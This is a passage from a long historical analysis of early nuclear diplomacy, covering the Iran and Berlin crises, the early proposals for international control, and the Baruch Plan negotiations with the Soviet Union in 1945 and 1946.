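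Stalin also thought he was getting oil in return. *Stalin's final hope to secure a Soviet foothold in Iran's government* records that he had secured a contract for oil production in northern Iran by 1946. The Iranian army retook Azerbaijan that December, and the Iranian parliament rejected the oil agreement in 1947. Qavam arguably got more out of Stalin than Byrnes did, even though Iran had no atomic weapons.

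Fawcett (2014), in *Revisiting the Iranian Crisis of 1946*, considers the motives of the main governments still in need of study, and it would be rash to rule out the bomb as one of Stalin's considerations. If it did matter, it mattered in a dispute where he had promised to leave Iran, had much less at stake than in Romania, and expected something in return, and a threat that works only under those conditions is of limited use.

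### Berlin, 1948 to 1949

In Berlin, it was Stalin who tried to coerce the Western powers. They were building a separate West German state, and in June 1948 they introduced a new currency in their zones. Stalin wanted them to reverse course, so on 24 June Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the city's western sectors, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone and held about two million people. The Western garrisons there had roughly five battalions without heavy weapons, and four Soviet divisions stood within 25 miles. The airlift officially began on 26 June.

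Truman's most overt use of the bomb in diplomacy followed in July. On 17 and 18 July, some sixty B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, crossed the Atlantic and landed at three British bases (Butler, 2020, *History of Bombers in Europe*). Prime Minister Clement Attlee had approved a stay of thirty days. The two governments extended it to sixty and then ninety, and eventually agreed that American forces could remain indefinitely.

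The deployment was a signal that Truman might use atomic weapons to defend Western Europe, but none of these B-29s could carry an atomic bomb, and there were no atomic bombs in Britain. Holloway writes that after 1945 the United States sent no nuclear weapons abroad until 1951. On 21 July, three days after the last of the B-29s arrived, Truman refused a request from the armed services to take custody of the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

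Stalin may or may not have seen through it. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat spying for the Soviet Union, had been handling atomic matters at the embassy in Washington and could have told Moscow a good deal. But the signal did not depend entirely on those sixty aircraft. The United States had others that could carry the bomb, though not many, and the bases they would need in a war were now open to American crews. The two governments had not yet agreed on the terms for using those bases. *No Blank Cheque (2007)* examines the long discussions that followed over how American bombers would operate from British soil in an atomic attack on the Soviet Union.

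If the purpose was to make Stalin lift the blockade, it did not obviously succeed. The blockade lasted another ten months, and by then the airlift and the counter-blockade had given him other reasons to end it. The Western powers had also gone ahead with the West German state he had set out to prevent.

The more usual claim is that the bombers helped to deter an attack. Air Combat Command's *B-29 deterring communist agression*, a caption published by the American air force, makes this claim. Soviet forces harassed Western aircraft but did not seriously try to stop them, even by jamming their radio and radar. However, they had already left the airlift alone for three weeks before the B-29s reached Britain, when Soviet officials still expected it to fail and had little reason to risk a war over it. Their conduct did not visibly change when the bombers arrived. This is evidence against the deployment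 as the cause of Soviet restraint, but not against the monopoly, which the United States had held throughout.

### Holding Stalin back in Europe

A deterrent threat is easier to comply with than a coercive one. Stalin could leave Western Europe alone without admitting that anyone had frightened him, whereas a retreat from Romania would have been public. The deterrent threat was also easier to believe. Suppose again, with invented figures, that an atomic attack would mean a loss of 100. If Stalin saw a 0.5 per cent chance of an attack when he refused a demand over Romania, his expected loss from refusing was only 0.5. If he saw a 50 per cent chance when his army marched to the Rhine, his expected loss from marching was 50. The same few bombs could therefore be almost worthless for enforcing a demand over Romania and still be a formidable deterrent to an invasion of Western Europe.

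It is much harder to show that they had this effect. Gavin points out in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* that historians of deterrence are trying to explain why a war never happened, and that there are credible explanations that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Several applied in the late 1940s. The Soviet Union was exhausted, it had a new empire in Eastern Europe to secure, and the United States had just shown how much conventional force it could raise in three years. There is no good evidence that Stalin planned to invade Western Europe and dropped the plan because of the bomb.

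Gavin also warns that one side's deterrence can look like coercion to the other, and Berlin is a good example. The Americans saw the B-29s as a defence of rights they already held, but to Moscow the same aircraft could look like cover for the division of Germany.

The monopoly's effect on American behaviour is easier to trace. Holloway argues that the bomb gave Washington the confidence to promise to defend Western Europe, which it did formally in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The war plans show that the army could not have kept that promise in 1949. Here the monopoly did give the United States an option that would otherwise have been much more expensive. That option outlasted the monopoly, since American nuclear weapons went on protecting Western Europe long after the Soviet Union had its own.

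### Statistical studies of nuclear coercion

The United States may simply have been unlucky in these three crises with the Soviet Union, so political scientists have looked for a pattern in more cases. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. They counted a threat as successful if the target complied without the challenger having to fight a serious war. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for states without them. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found no sign that nuclear weapons helped.

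Their explanation is that a coercive threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants by force, or could punish refusal without serious consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both. An atomic bomb could not have installed a new government in Bucharest, and dropping one to punish Stalin for keeping the old government would have started a world war.

Selection effects make such figures hard to interpret. Nuclear states may make harder demands, and weaker states may give way before anyone threatens them, in which case the successes never enter the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but statistical methods cannot recover concessions that left no record.

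Matthew Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, for a total of 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its basic goals in 14 of 26 cases, and the side with fewer in 4. He argues that the state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one, so its opponent tends to back down first.

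Kroenig and Sechser and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig counts a state as winning a crisis if it defends what it already has, which is deterrence, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at demands for change. Kroenig also enters both sides of every crisis, which makes his sample seem larger than it is, because one side's victory is usually the other's defeat. His data cannot include the American monopoly, since the Soviet Union did not yet have the bomb, but his theory should still apply to it. The United States was safe from atomic attack in 1948 and should have been able to take greater risks than Stalin, yet Stalin blockaded Berlin.

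In *Tempting Fate* (2019), Paul Avey examines why states without the bomb confront states that have it. He compares four sets of confrontations: Iraq with the United States, Egypt with Israel, China with the United States in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union with the United States from 1946 to 1948. Avey argues that leaders without the bomb judge when the drawbacks of using it would outweigh the benefits for a nuclear opponent, and then keep the dispute within those limits. A weak state can sometimes go as far as war, because it poses too small a danger to justify an atomic attack. The Soviet Union was strong enough to threaten all of Western Europe, so it had to be more careful. Four sets of cases cannot show how often this happens, but the Soviet one matches Stalin's conduct in Berlin, where he stopped the trains but let aircraft through.

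## Early proposals to approach Moscow, 1944 to 1945

Before Byrnes tried to use the bomb as a source of pressure in London, several people who knew about it had urged the United States to approach Stalin early and propose joint control of atomic energy. Nobody made the offer in the form they wanted, and some historians regard this as the first missed opportunity of the atomic age.

### Bohr, Churchill and Roosevelt

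Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British scientists working with the Manhattan Project. He made the case for an agreement on control of atomic weapons to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to President Franklin Roosevelt that August. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long passages from the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt, in which he warned that without agreement on control, any temporary advantage, however great, might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security".

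Bohr thought other industrial countries would build the bomb too, because the project had taken less effort than physicists had expected and they kept finding easier ways to make fissile material. He believed governments could prevent a secret race only by opening their laboratories, factories and military preparations to one another, and that none would do so without a guarantee of its own security. For a first meeting, he proposed only that the Western allies ask what attitude Moscow would take if such a weapon proved possible, which they could do without explaining how to build one. He didn't expect to settle the larger questions there, but he thought each side would learn something about the other's sincerity.

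Bohr thought the timing mattered a great deal. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he warned that an approach made after the work was far advanced could look like "an attempt at coercion". He was not counting on Soviet goodwill. Writing in The New York Review of Books, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled that Bohr was quite certain the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood. Bohr also knew, according to the government history *The Manhattan Project*, that the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942, so he had reason to think that telling them it existed would reveal little.

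Churchill was unimpressed, and told Bohr that the new bomb was just going to be bigger than existing ones and made no difference to the principles of war (quoted in Kimball, 2007, *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*). Bohr tried again by letter. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), he relayed word from a friend of the president that Roosevelt saw both grave dangers and unique opportunities in the project. But that September, Churchill and Roosevelt met at Roosevelt's home and rejected any move towards an international agreement. Their *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) also called for enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

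Roosevelt may never have understood the proposal. A few days later he asked Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime scientific research, whether Bohr could be trusted and how his friend Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, had heard of the project. Bush's note of the meeting, *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), shows that Bush believed Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and then have Britain and America use it to keep the peace. This was close to the reverse of what Bohr had written.

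A clearer explanation might not have changed the answer. Kimball suggests that Roosevelt saw no need to decide until the weapon worked, and that telling Stalin about it while refusing to share it could have started an open quarrel. Roosevelt had known since at least September 1943 that Soviet spies had penetrated the project.

In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush feared that an Anglo-American monopoly would drive the Soviet Union to extraordinary secret efforts and lead to a clash, perhaps twenty years later. On 30 September, he and James Conant, another senior science administrator, set out an alternative for Stimson. They thought another country could catch up in three or four years. They proposed that all countries exchange their scientific findings freely through an international body, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, plant or military facility in the world.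 Manufacturing and military details would stay secret. Bush was also interested in trying such rules on biological weapons first.

Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the paper to Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. Stimson doubted that anyone could hold the president's attention long enough. The Hyde Park agreement had already ruled out an international approach, but neither man knew this because Roosevelt had not shown it to any of his advisers. After Roosevelt's death, American officials could not find an authenticated copy of the agreement, and Stimson had to ask the British for one, which came with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. In the summer of 1945 the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, put off another paper by Bush and Conant until after the Potsdam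 conference.

### Stimson's change of mind

The case for relying on the lead was already familiar. In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), Groves wrote that if the United States stayed ahead in atomic weapons, its future would be "much safer" and world peace more likely. Two days later, however, in his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Stimson told Truman that no other country could catch up for some years but that the American position would almost certainly not last. Even so, at Potsdam in July, Stimson wanted to use the head start to obtain changes in the Soviet political system before sharing anything.

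By September Stimson had given up that idea. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) is dated 11 September, the day the foreign ministers met in London. In the covering letter he told Truman that the bomb could not serve as a direct lever for changing the Soviet system, and that the Russians would resent a demand for change so much that change would become less likely. He warned that if the Americans merely went on negotiating, "having this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder to build their own bomb.

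Stimson estimated that the Soviet Union would take between four and twenty years to get the bomb. He cared less about the date than about whether the Soviets would by then be willing partners in controlling the weapon. He accepted that an early approach might let Soviet scientists build a bomb a little sooner, but judged this the smaller risk.

He suggested that the United States offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It might also impound its existing bombs if the three governments agreed never to use one in war without the consent of all three. They could also share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. He wanted Washington to make the offer directly to Moscow, with British backing, because he thought the Soviet government would not take a debate among many small nations seriously.

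The memorandum has two weaknesses. Stimson proposed to make the approach only once "our immediate political considerations" made it appropriate, so Byrnes could fairly reply that the time had not come. It also doesn't mention verification, although Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson later that month, told colleagues in October that the plan rested on a right of visitation. Without verification, the United States might have stopped its work while the Soviet Union carried on in secret.

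### The cabinet meeting of 21 September

Truman discussed the question with his cabinet on 21 September. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) gives a sentence or two for most speakers, enough to show roughly where they stood.

| Position | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Agreed with Stimson | Acheson, Patterson, Schwellenbach, Fleming, McNutt, Blandford |
| Leaned towards Stimson | Hannegan, Wallace, Fortas |
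| Wanted to keep the secret | Vinson, Clark, Anderson |
| Wanted to wait | Krug, Snyder, McKellar |
| No clear position in the notes | Forrestal, Crowley |

Stimson said that the United States would not be giving away a secret, because the secret would come out anyway. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, saw no alternative to Stimson's approach. Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, asked whether the country would be giving everything and receiving nothing. He recalled that it had scrapped part of its navy after the previous war and then been caught unprepared by Japan. Tom Clark, the attorney general, wanted to keep carrying "a big stick". Julius Krug agreed with Stimson in principle but proposed a six-month cooling-off period before any decision.

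The count overstates the support for Stimson's plan. Truman told the meeting that they were considering exchanging only scientific knowledge, not industrial methods, and the notes record no discussion of stopping bomb production. Vinson objected to a gift that Stimson had not proposed, and some of those who agreed with Stimson may have endorsed little more than scientific exchange.

Truman asked for written views. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* backed the full proposal, including the halt to production, and noted that it did not require anyone to reveal how to make a bomb. Acheson's reply, summarised in the archive entry *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023), added terms that Stimson had left out. He wanted both sides to renounce further weapons work under adequate inspection and to exchange scientific information gradually.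 Under his plan, the first approach would disclose nothing substantial beyond what was already public. He also warned that the Soviet Union might take a bad view of atomic development shared only with Britain and Canada.

Truman did not make the approach. On 8 October he announced that the United States would not tell other countries how to produce bombs, and the Soviet news agency TASS passed the American press reaction to Moscow the next day. Byrnes, back from London, wanted to see whether the powers could work out "a decent peace" before discussing the bomb with anyone abroad, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) for 10 October. Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, asked whether they meant to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

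Later that month Oppenheimer told Byrnes that somebody should have approached Stalin a month earlier. Byrnes replied that American representatives had trouble moving around Romania and Bulgaria, and asked how inspectors could move freely in the Soviet Union. According to the State Department minutes of 23 October, Oppenheimer finally admitted that the situation there was pretty bad.

### From Washington to Moscow

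Truman made his first formal proposal on 15 November 1945, in an Agreed Declaration with Attlee and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister. The three leaders offered to exchange basic scientific information with any country that would reciprocate. They would withhold practical industrial knowledge until there were enforceable safeguards, and they asked the United Nations to set up a commission to work these out.

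This was close to the procedure Stimson had advised against, because the atomic partners had settled their position without the Soviet Union and then sent the matter to an international body. While Washington was offering international control, it was also renewing an exclusive partnership. The next day the partners initialled a separate memorandum promising one another "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy, as Acheson (1946) later reminded the president in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*.

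Bush had meanwhile drawn up a plan that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe as the first American proposal to proceed in stages. A United Nations agency would begin by spreading scientific information and giving scientists access to basic research. An inspection system would come next, together with a gradual exchange of information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical knowledge. In the last stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. The United States would have lost little if Moscow broke the agreement early on, but the Soviet Union would be opening its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs.

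Bush and Groves (1945) tried to make that wait more tolerable in a short supplement, *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*. They suggested that the United States keep producing fissile material but announce, at a suitable point in the talks, that it would store the material as metal bars instead of assembling it into bombs. Inspectors could check the bars later. Groves was among the firmest believers in a long monopoly, so his signature suggests that he thought the gesture safe. The plan would have ruled out only a sudden attack, which American crews were hardly able to mount.

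Byrnes, who no longer expected the bomb to win him concessions, took a modified version of Bush's plan to Moscow in December. The State Department's draft allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. On 26 December the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to sponsor a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946, according to the American government chronology *Disarmament Negotiations*.

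The agreement is limited evidence of Soviet willingness to cooperate, because it created a commission for talks but required neither side to stop building bombs or admit inspectors. The Department of Energy points out that the Soviet Union could also veto any action it disliked, since the commission would report to the Security Council.

### Would an earlier offer have worked?

Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Acheson had succeeded in placing atomic energy under international control. Without an early approach to Moscow, Stalin's behaviour in London bore out Bohr's prediction that delay would make an offer look like coercion, and Stimson's that visible possession of the bomb would increase Soviet distrust. This is the best evidence that an early approach could have helped.

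But Stalin had already ordered a full-scale effort to build a bomb on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson signed his memorandum. Holloway writes that Stalin saw Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deprive it of gains in the Far East and give the Americans the upper hand in the postwar settlement. His spies had told him of the British research as early as September 1941, so he also knew that his allies had been hiding the project from him. In November, the month of the Agreed Declaration, Beria sent a physicist to Copenhagen with technical questions for Bohr. Any government might have tried this, so it hardly proves bad faith, but it shows that Moscow was still pursuing its own bomb.

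Bohr's chance was better than Stimson's in one respect, because an approach in 1944 would have come before the August 1945 decree, while the Soviet project was still small. But Soviet scientists were telling Stalin, according to Kimball, that a bomb would take ten to twenty years. He might have seen little reason to open his country to inspectors over such a distant weapon. After Hiroshima he took the danger seriously, but he was also convinced that he needed a bomb.

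Bohr thought control required an open world, but Stalin's rule depended on keeping the Soviet Union closed, so inspection would have been difficult at either date. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the later negotiations "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. They point to mistrust that had been growing since early 1945 and to conflicting interests around the world. Both were present when Stimson wrote, but they were weaker in the middle of 1944, when the three powers were still fighting Germany.

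A treaty was therefore unlikely, but a conversation might still have been worth trying. To use invented figures, if a workable agreement was worth 100 to the United States, and a rebuff meant a loss of 3 because Soviet scientists had learned something useful, the conversation made sense with anything above about a 3 per cent chance of success. Stopping production without inspection was much riskier. If a secret Soviet programme would then have meant a loss of 60, the chance of success had to exceed about 38 per cent. Even on a gloomy view of Stalin, Bohr's opening question had a good enough chance to be worth asking. Stimson's halt to production probably did not justify the risk, unless it was combined with Acheson's inspections.

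The documents show that Roosevelt rejected an approach, that Truman received detailed arguments for one but did not act on them in September, and that Stalin had committed himself to a bomb before Truman's cabinet met. They don't show how Stalin would have answered an offer, and even a full Soviet archive might not, because he never received one. It is harder still to know whether a failed approach would have left him a little less suspicious.

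Belief in a long lead made waiting seem to carry little risk. Groves is the clearest example. He expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb and thought the weapon would give the United States a lasting military and diplomatic advantage. Byrnes sided with him in October, though he gave other reasons. Patterson drew the opposite conclusion from similar forecasts, arguing that because the monopoly would end within twenty years at most, the United States should use its best efforts now to prevent an arms race.

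The optimists missed how much relations with Moscow could worsen while the American lead lasted. Krug proposed a pause of six months, which seemed trivial against a lead estimated at four to twenty years. The pause would have ended on 21 March 1946, more than three years before the monopoly did. By then the Soviet Union had missed its deadline for leaving Iran, news had broken of a Soviet spy ring that had sought atomic secrets, and Churchill had given his "Iron Curtain" speech.

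## The Baruch Plan and the failure of international control, 1946

The United States eventually made Moscow a detailed offer. In January 1946 Byrnes set up a committee under Acheson to study what an agreement on atomic energy would have to contain. The committee, whose members included Bush, Conant and Groves, gave the work to five consultants. They were Oppenheimer, three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies, and David Lilienthal, who then ran a federal power agency. After seven weeks of almost full-time work, they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which explained how an international body could take over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

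### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants first considered, and unanimously rejected, the arrangement most people had in mind, in which every country would promise not to make bombs, keep running its own atomic industry for peaceful purposes, and admit inspectors. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to work out what its owners intended to do with the plutonium.

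The practical obstacles to inspection were just as serious. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant for separating uranium-235 would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able people would want such a job, and thought those who took it would fall behind the technology and not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them. Inspection would also leave the rivalry in place, because a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

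The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body could lawfully mine uranium or run a plutonium reactor, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the agreement, and inspectors would not have to judge what he planned to do with the ore. The scheme relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useless without a fair amount of uranium to start with. Whoever controlled uranium would therefore control the rest, at least for the ten or twenty years the consultants were willing to look ahead.

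The new body would still have had to find any secret mines. The consultants admitted the risk, but thought that a whole bomb programme, from mine to weapon, was too big to hide. The Soviet programme gives reason to doubt this, since American intelligence knew too little about its plants in 1949 to target them. But the new body would have had geologists on the ground, with the right to re-examine any region. For other suspicious sites, the consultants suggested that it take its evidence to something like the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in. A government with something to hide might have refused, but the refusal would have been a warning.

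### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The consultants called the new body the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. It would also run the mines, the refineries, the plants that separated uranium-235 and the reactors that made plutonium, and own all the fissile material they produced. Only the Authority would do research on atomic explosives, so that nobody could surprise it with a new kind of bomb. Countries and companies could do the rest, much of it under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors, and eventually operating power stations on fuel leased from the Authority.

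The consultants considered these power stations safe because the Authority would lease them only "denatured" fuel, meaning uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with something that made it useless for bombs. They estimated that a country that seized a station's fuel would need two or three years to make a few bombs. This is reasonable for uranium, since uranium-235 diluted with enough ordinary uranium will not work in a bomb until somebody enriches it again. They were wrong about plutonium, though, because the obvious diluent, the isotope plutonium-240, makes a bomb harder to design and its yield less predictable but does not prevent an explosion. Zaidi and Dafoe go slightly too far when they call denaturing technically impossible, but the mistake was serious because the consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from these stations. Doubts soon arose, and the State Department's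 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press statement of 9 April, describes how Groves assembled leading Manhattan Project scientists to review how much safety denaturing offered.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, and a United Nations guard would have been little more than a token. The consultants relied instead on what they called a strategic balance. The charter would distribute reactors, separation plants and stockpiles among countries so that nobody could gain much by seizing the local ones. They pointed out that all such plants were then in the United States, and that other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret projects of their own.

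The balance would work by giving everyone the same warning. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal that summer, said a country that seized a working plant might need twelve months to make a bomb, while a country starting from nothing would need several years. If all the plants were in one country, it could seize them and have a monopoly for years, but if every major power had plants, the others would notice the seizure, take over their own, and have bombs at about the same time. Secret preparation could still give the aggressor a head start of some months, which the consultants wanted to shorten by keeping stockpiles small and designing the plants to be as little use for bombs as possible.

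The plan would have ended the American monopoly for good, but the consultants argued that it would end anyway within five to twenty years. They insisted that the Authority begin with raw materials and left the rest of the timetable to negotiation. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. The committee also estimated that the first release of information would shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by a year at most. The consultants added that if the plan collapsed halfway, the existing plants would still be on American soil.

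### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier and adviser to earlier presidents, to represent the United States on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the proposals for the Authority, the distribution of plants and the gradual release of information. He conceded that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. His other changes were more controversial.

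Baruch's most important change concerned punishment. The consultants had wanted early warning of a violation so that other countries could respond, but had not said how they should. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix swift and certain penalties for five offences, among them possessing a bomb, separating bomb material and seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto such penalties in the Security Council. Baruch therefore demanded that no country be able to use a veto to protect a violator.

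Removing the veto on punishment for violations would have exposed the Soviet Union to votes it was almost sure to lose, since most members of the United Nations then sided with the United States, and it would have gained the Americans very little. As Zaidi and Dafoe observe, the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was the threat of war, and the veto could not have stopped other countries from fighting. Baruch was right that a treaty without consequences would not reassure anyone, but he made agreement conditional on a voting rule that could not supply them.

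He was also more accommodating to private business. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he shifted mining and refining to private industry, but his speech is vaguer. He proposed to bring uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", but said the form of control would depend on the deposit, and he wanted as little interference as possible with existing private and state enterprises. A company might have kept its mine under licence. That would have weakened the original scheme's most useful feature, because inspectors would again have had to tell lawful mines from unlawful ones.

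Finally, Baruch called for an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium, which for Stalin meant letting foreigners map Soviet deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the survey as a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would have given up so little by then that it could abandon the plan at almost no loss. They list the survey among Baruch's changes, but the consultants had already made raw materials the Authority's first job. Baruch's main change to the timetable concerned when the United States would stop making bombs. The consultants had left this open, but he said it would stop, and dispose of the bombs it had, only after the control system was in effective operation and the penalties were in place.

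### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with a three-page draft treaty, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). He summarised its terms in a later debate, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Countries would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy any existing ones within three months. Within six months, each would pass laws to punish violators. Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would handle the exchange of information and compliance.

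Gromyko argued that governments should decide what to ban before discussing how to enforce the ban. When critics objected that a country might sign and then cheat, he answered that a country could cheat on any treaty. That is true, but few treaties leave a country that keeps its word so exposed to one that breaks it. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records another of his arguments, that civilised countries had already outlawed gas and germ warfare. The precedent was weak, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its manufacture. The major powers kept large stocks throughout the Second World War, and fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to prevent their use.

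At first he offered little on verification. *Atomic Energy Control*, a news report from the end of July 1946 in Papers Past, reports that he told a private meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. He also denied that Moscow wanted to leave punishment entirely to national courts, and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions. The Soviet veto would have prevented the Council from imposing them on the Soviet Union.

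### The problem of stages

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons, but the order of steps in their proposals shows that they disagreed about who should take the first risk. Baruch left many details to the future charter, and Gromyko set no date for his last step.

| Step | Baruch's order | Position at that point | Gromyko's order | Position at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
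| 1 | Countries ratify a charter; the United States releases some theoretical information | The Soviet Union has promised not to build a bomb. The United States has lost a few secrets. Both can leave easily | Countries renounce atomic weapons | Both have made a promise that nobody can check |
| 2 | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium | The Soviet Union has opened its territory. The United States can leave with its lead intact | The United States destroys its bombs within three months | The United States has lost its bombs but kept its plants. The Soviet Union can leave having lost nothing visible |
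| 3 | The Authority takes over mines and plants and builds more abroad | Both have given up control of their atomic industries. The United States still has bombs and can leave more safely | Each country passes laws against violators within six months | Each government polices itself |
| 4 | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stockpile | Neither has bombs, and both can leave on roughly equal terms | Committees work on information and compliance | The Soviet Union can veto whatever it dislikes |

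Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote to the president on 23 July that the Soviets had two cards, since the Americans did not know how far Soviet research had got or how much uranium and thorium the Soviets had. The American cards were much stronger, consisting of bombs, working plants, bombers and bases. Yet, in Wallace's account, the United States wanted the Soviets to show both their cards immediately, and would then decide whether to continue the game. Wallace thought that Americans in the same position would make a counterproposal for the record and devote their real efforts to building a bomb.

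The letter was unfair to Baruch in one respect. He had said that the charter should fix the stages, or the means of moving between them, so the United States would not have had a legal right to stop whenever it pleased. But nobody could have forced it to continue. Besides measuring Soviet ore, the survey would have taken foreign geologists through closed regions, where they would have learned the locations of the mines and possibly the plants. American bomber crews would have needed those locations in a war, and the Soviet Union could not have made them secret again if the agreement collapsed.

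Gromyko's proposal to destroy the bombs before controls were in place was less dangerous to the United States than it looked. The official American stockpile for 1946 was nine bombs, a little over a year and a half of production at the average rate of 1946 and 1947. His terms did not require the United States to dismantle Hanford or Oak Ridge, and the Soviet Union had no working reactor until that December, so if the treaty had broken down, the Americans could have rebuilt their bombs before the Soviets built any. Until then, though, they would have had no bombs to offset the Soviet army in Europe. The Department of Energy gives this as the reason Washington refused to surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls while American conventional forces were rapidly demobilizing.

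A simple calculation, again with invented figures, shows why the order of steps mattered so much. Suppose that a completed agreement is worth 50 to each side, and that the Soviet Union loses 30 if it admits the surveyors and the United States then walks away. Let *p* be the probability that the other side carries on. The Soviet Union should admit the surveyors only if

50*p* > 30(1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be above 37.5 per cent. If the United States would lose only 3 from a Soviet walkout at the same point, it needs a probability of just under 6 per cent. Gromyko's order put most of the early risk on the Americans instead. Each government proposed the sequence that required the other to be more trusting.

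In principle, smaller steps could have helped. If the Authority had surveyed the Soviet Union in ten parts, and the United States had locked away a tenth of its bombs after each, neither side would have been more than one step behind. Bush's staged plan of the previous November, and his and Groves's idea of storing fissile material as bars that inspectors could check, had moved toward this approach. But the steps were not really comparable, because the Americans could rebuild their bombs, while the Soviets could not make what the surveys revealed secret again. And to give up a tenth of its arsenal, Washington would have had to disclose the arsenal's size, which it kept secret even from its own war planners.

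### Bikini, the autumn talks and the vote

On 1 July 1946, less than two weeks after Gromyko's speech, American forces exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 25 July they exploded a second under water. The tests used up two bombs when the United States had very few. The navy had planned them months earlier to find out how ships would withstand atomic attack, and Soviet observers attended as guests. A commentator in *Pravda* wrote that the first bomb had done less damage to the old warships than to belief in American talk of disarmament. He would probably have criticised the Americans even without the tests, but the tests made it easier.

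The United States kept making atomic bombs. Truman wrote to Baruch on 10 July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that by the middle of 1946 his administration had given up any hope it had of international control and was negotiating only for propaganda. That may not be true of everyone involved, but it is hard to find an American concession after June that would disprove it.

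The Soviet position shifted a little. Holloway traces this in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center) through cables between Stalin and Molotov. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and Beria that the delegation's "passive defense" made it appear to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov still condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might find atomic bombs of their own, "and perhaps something else". But on 7 November he proposed that Moscow call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later.

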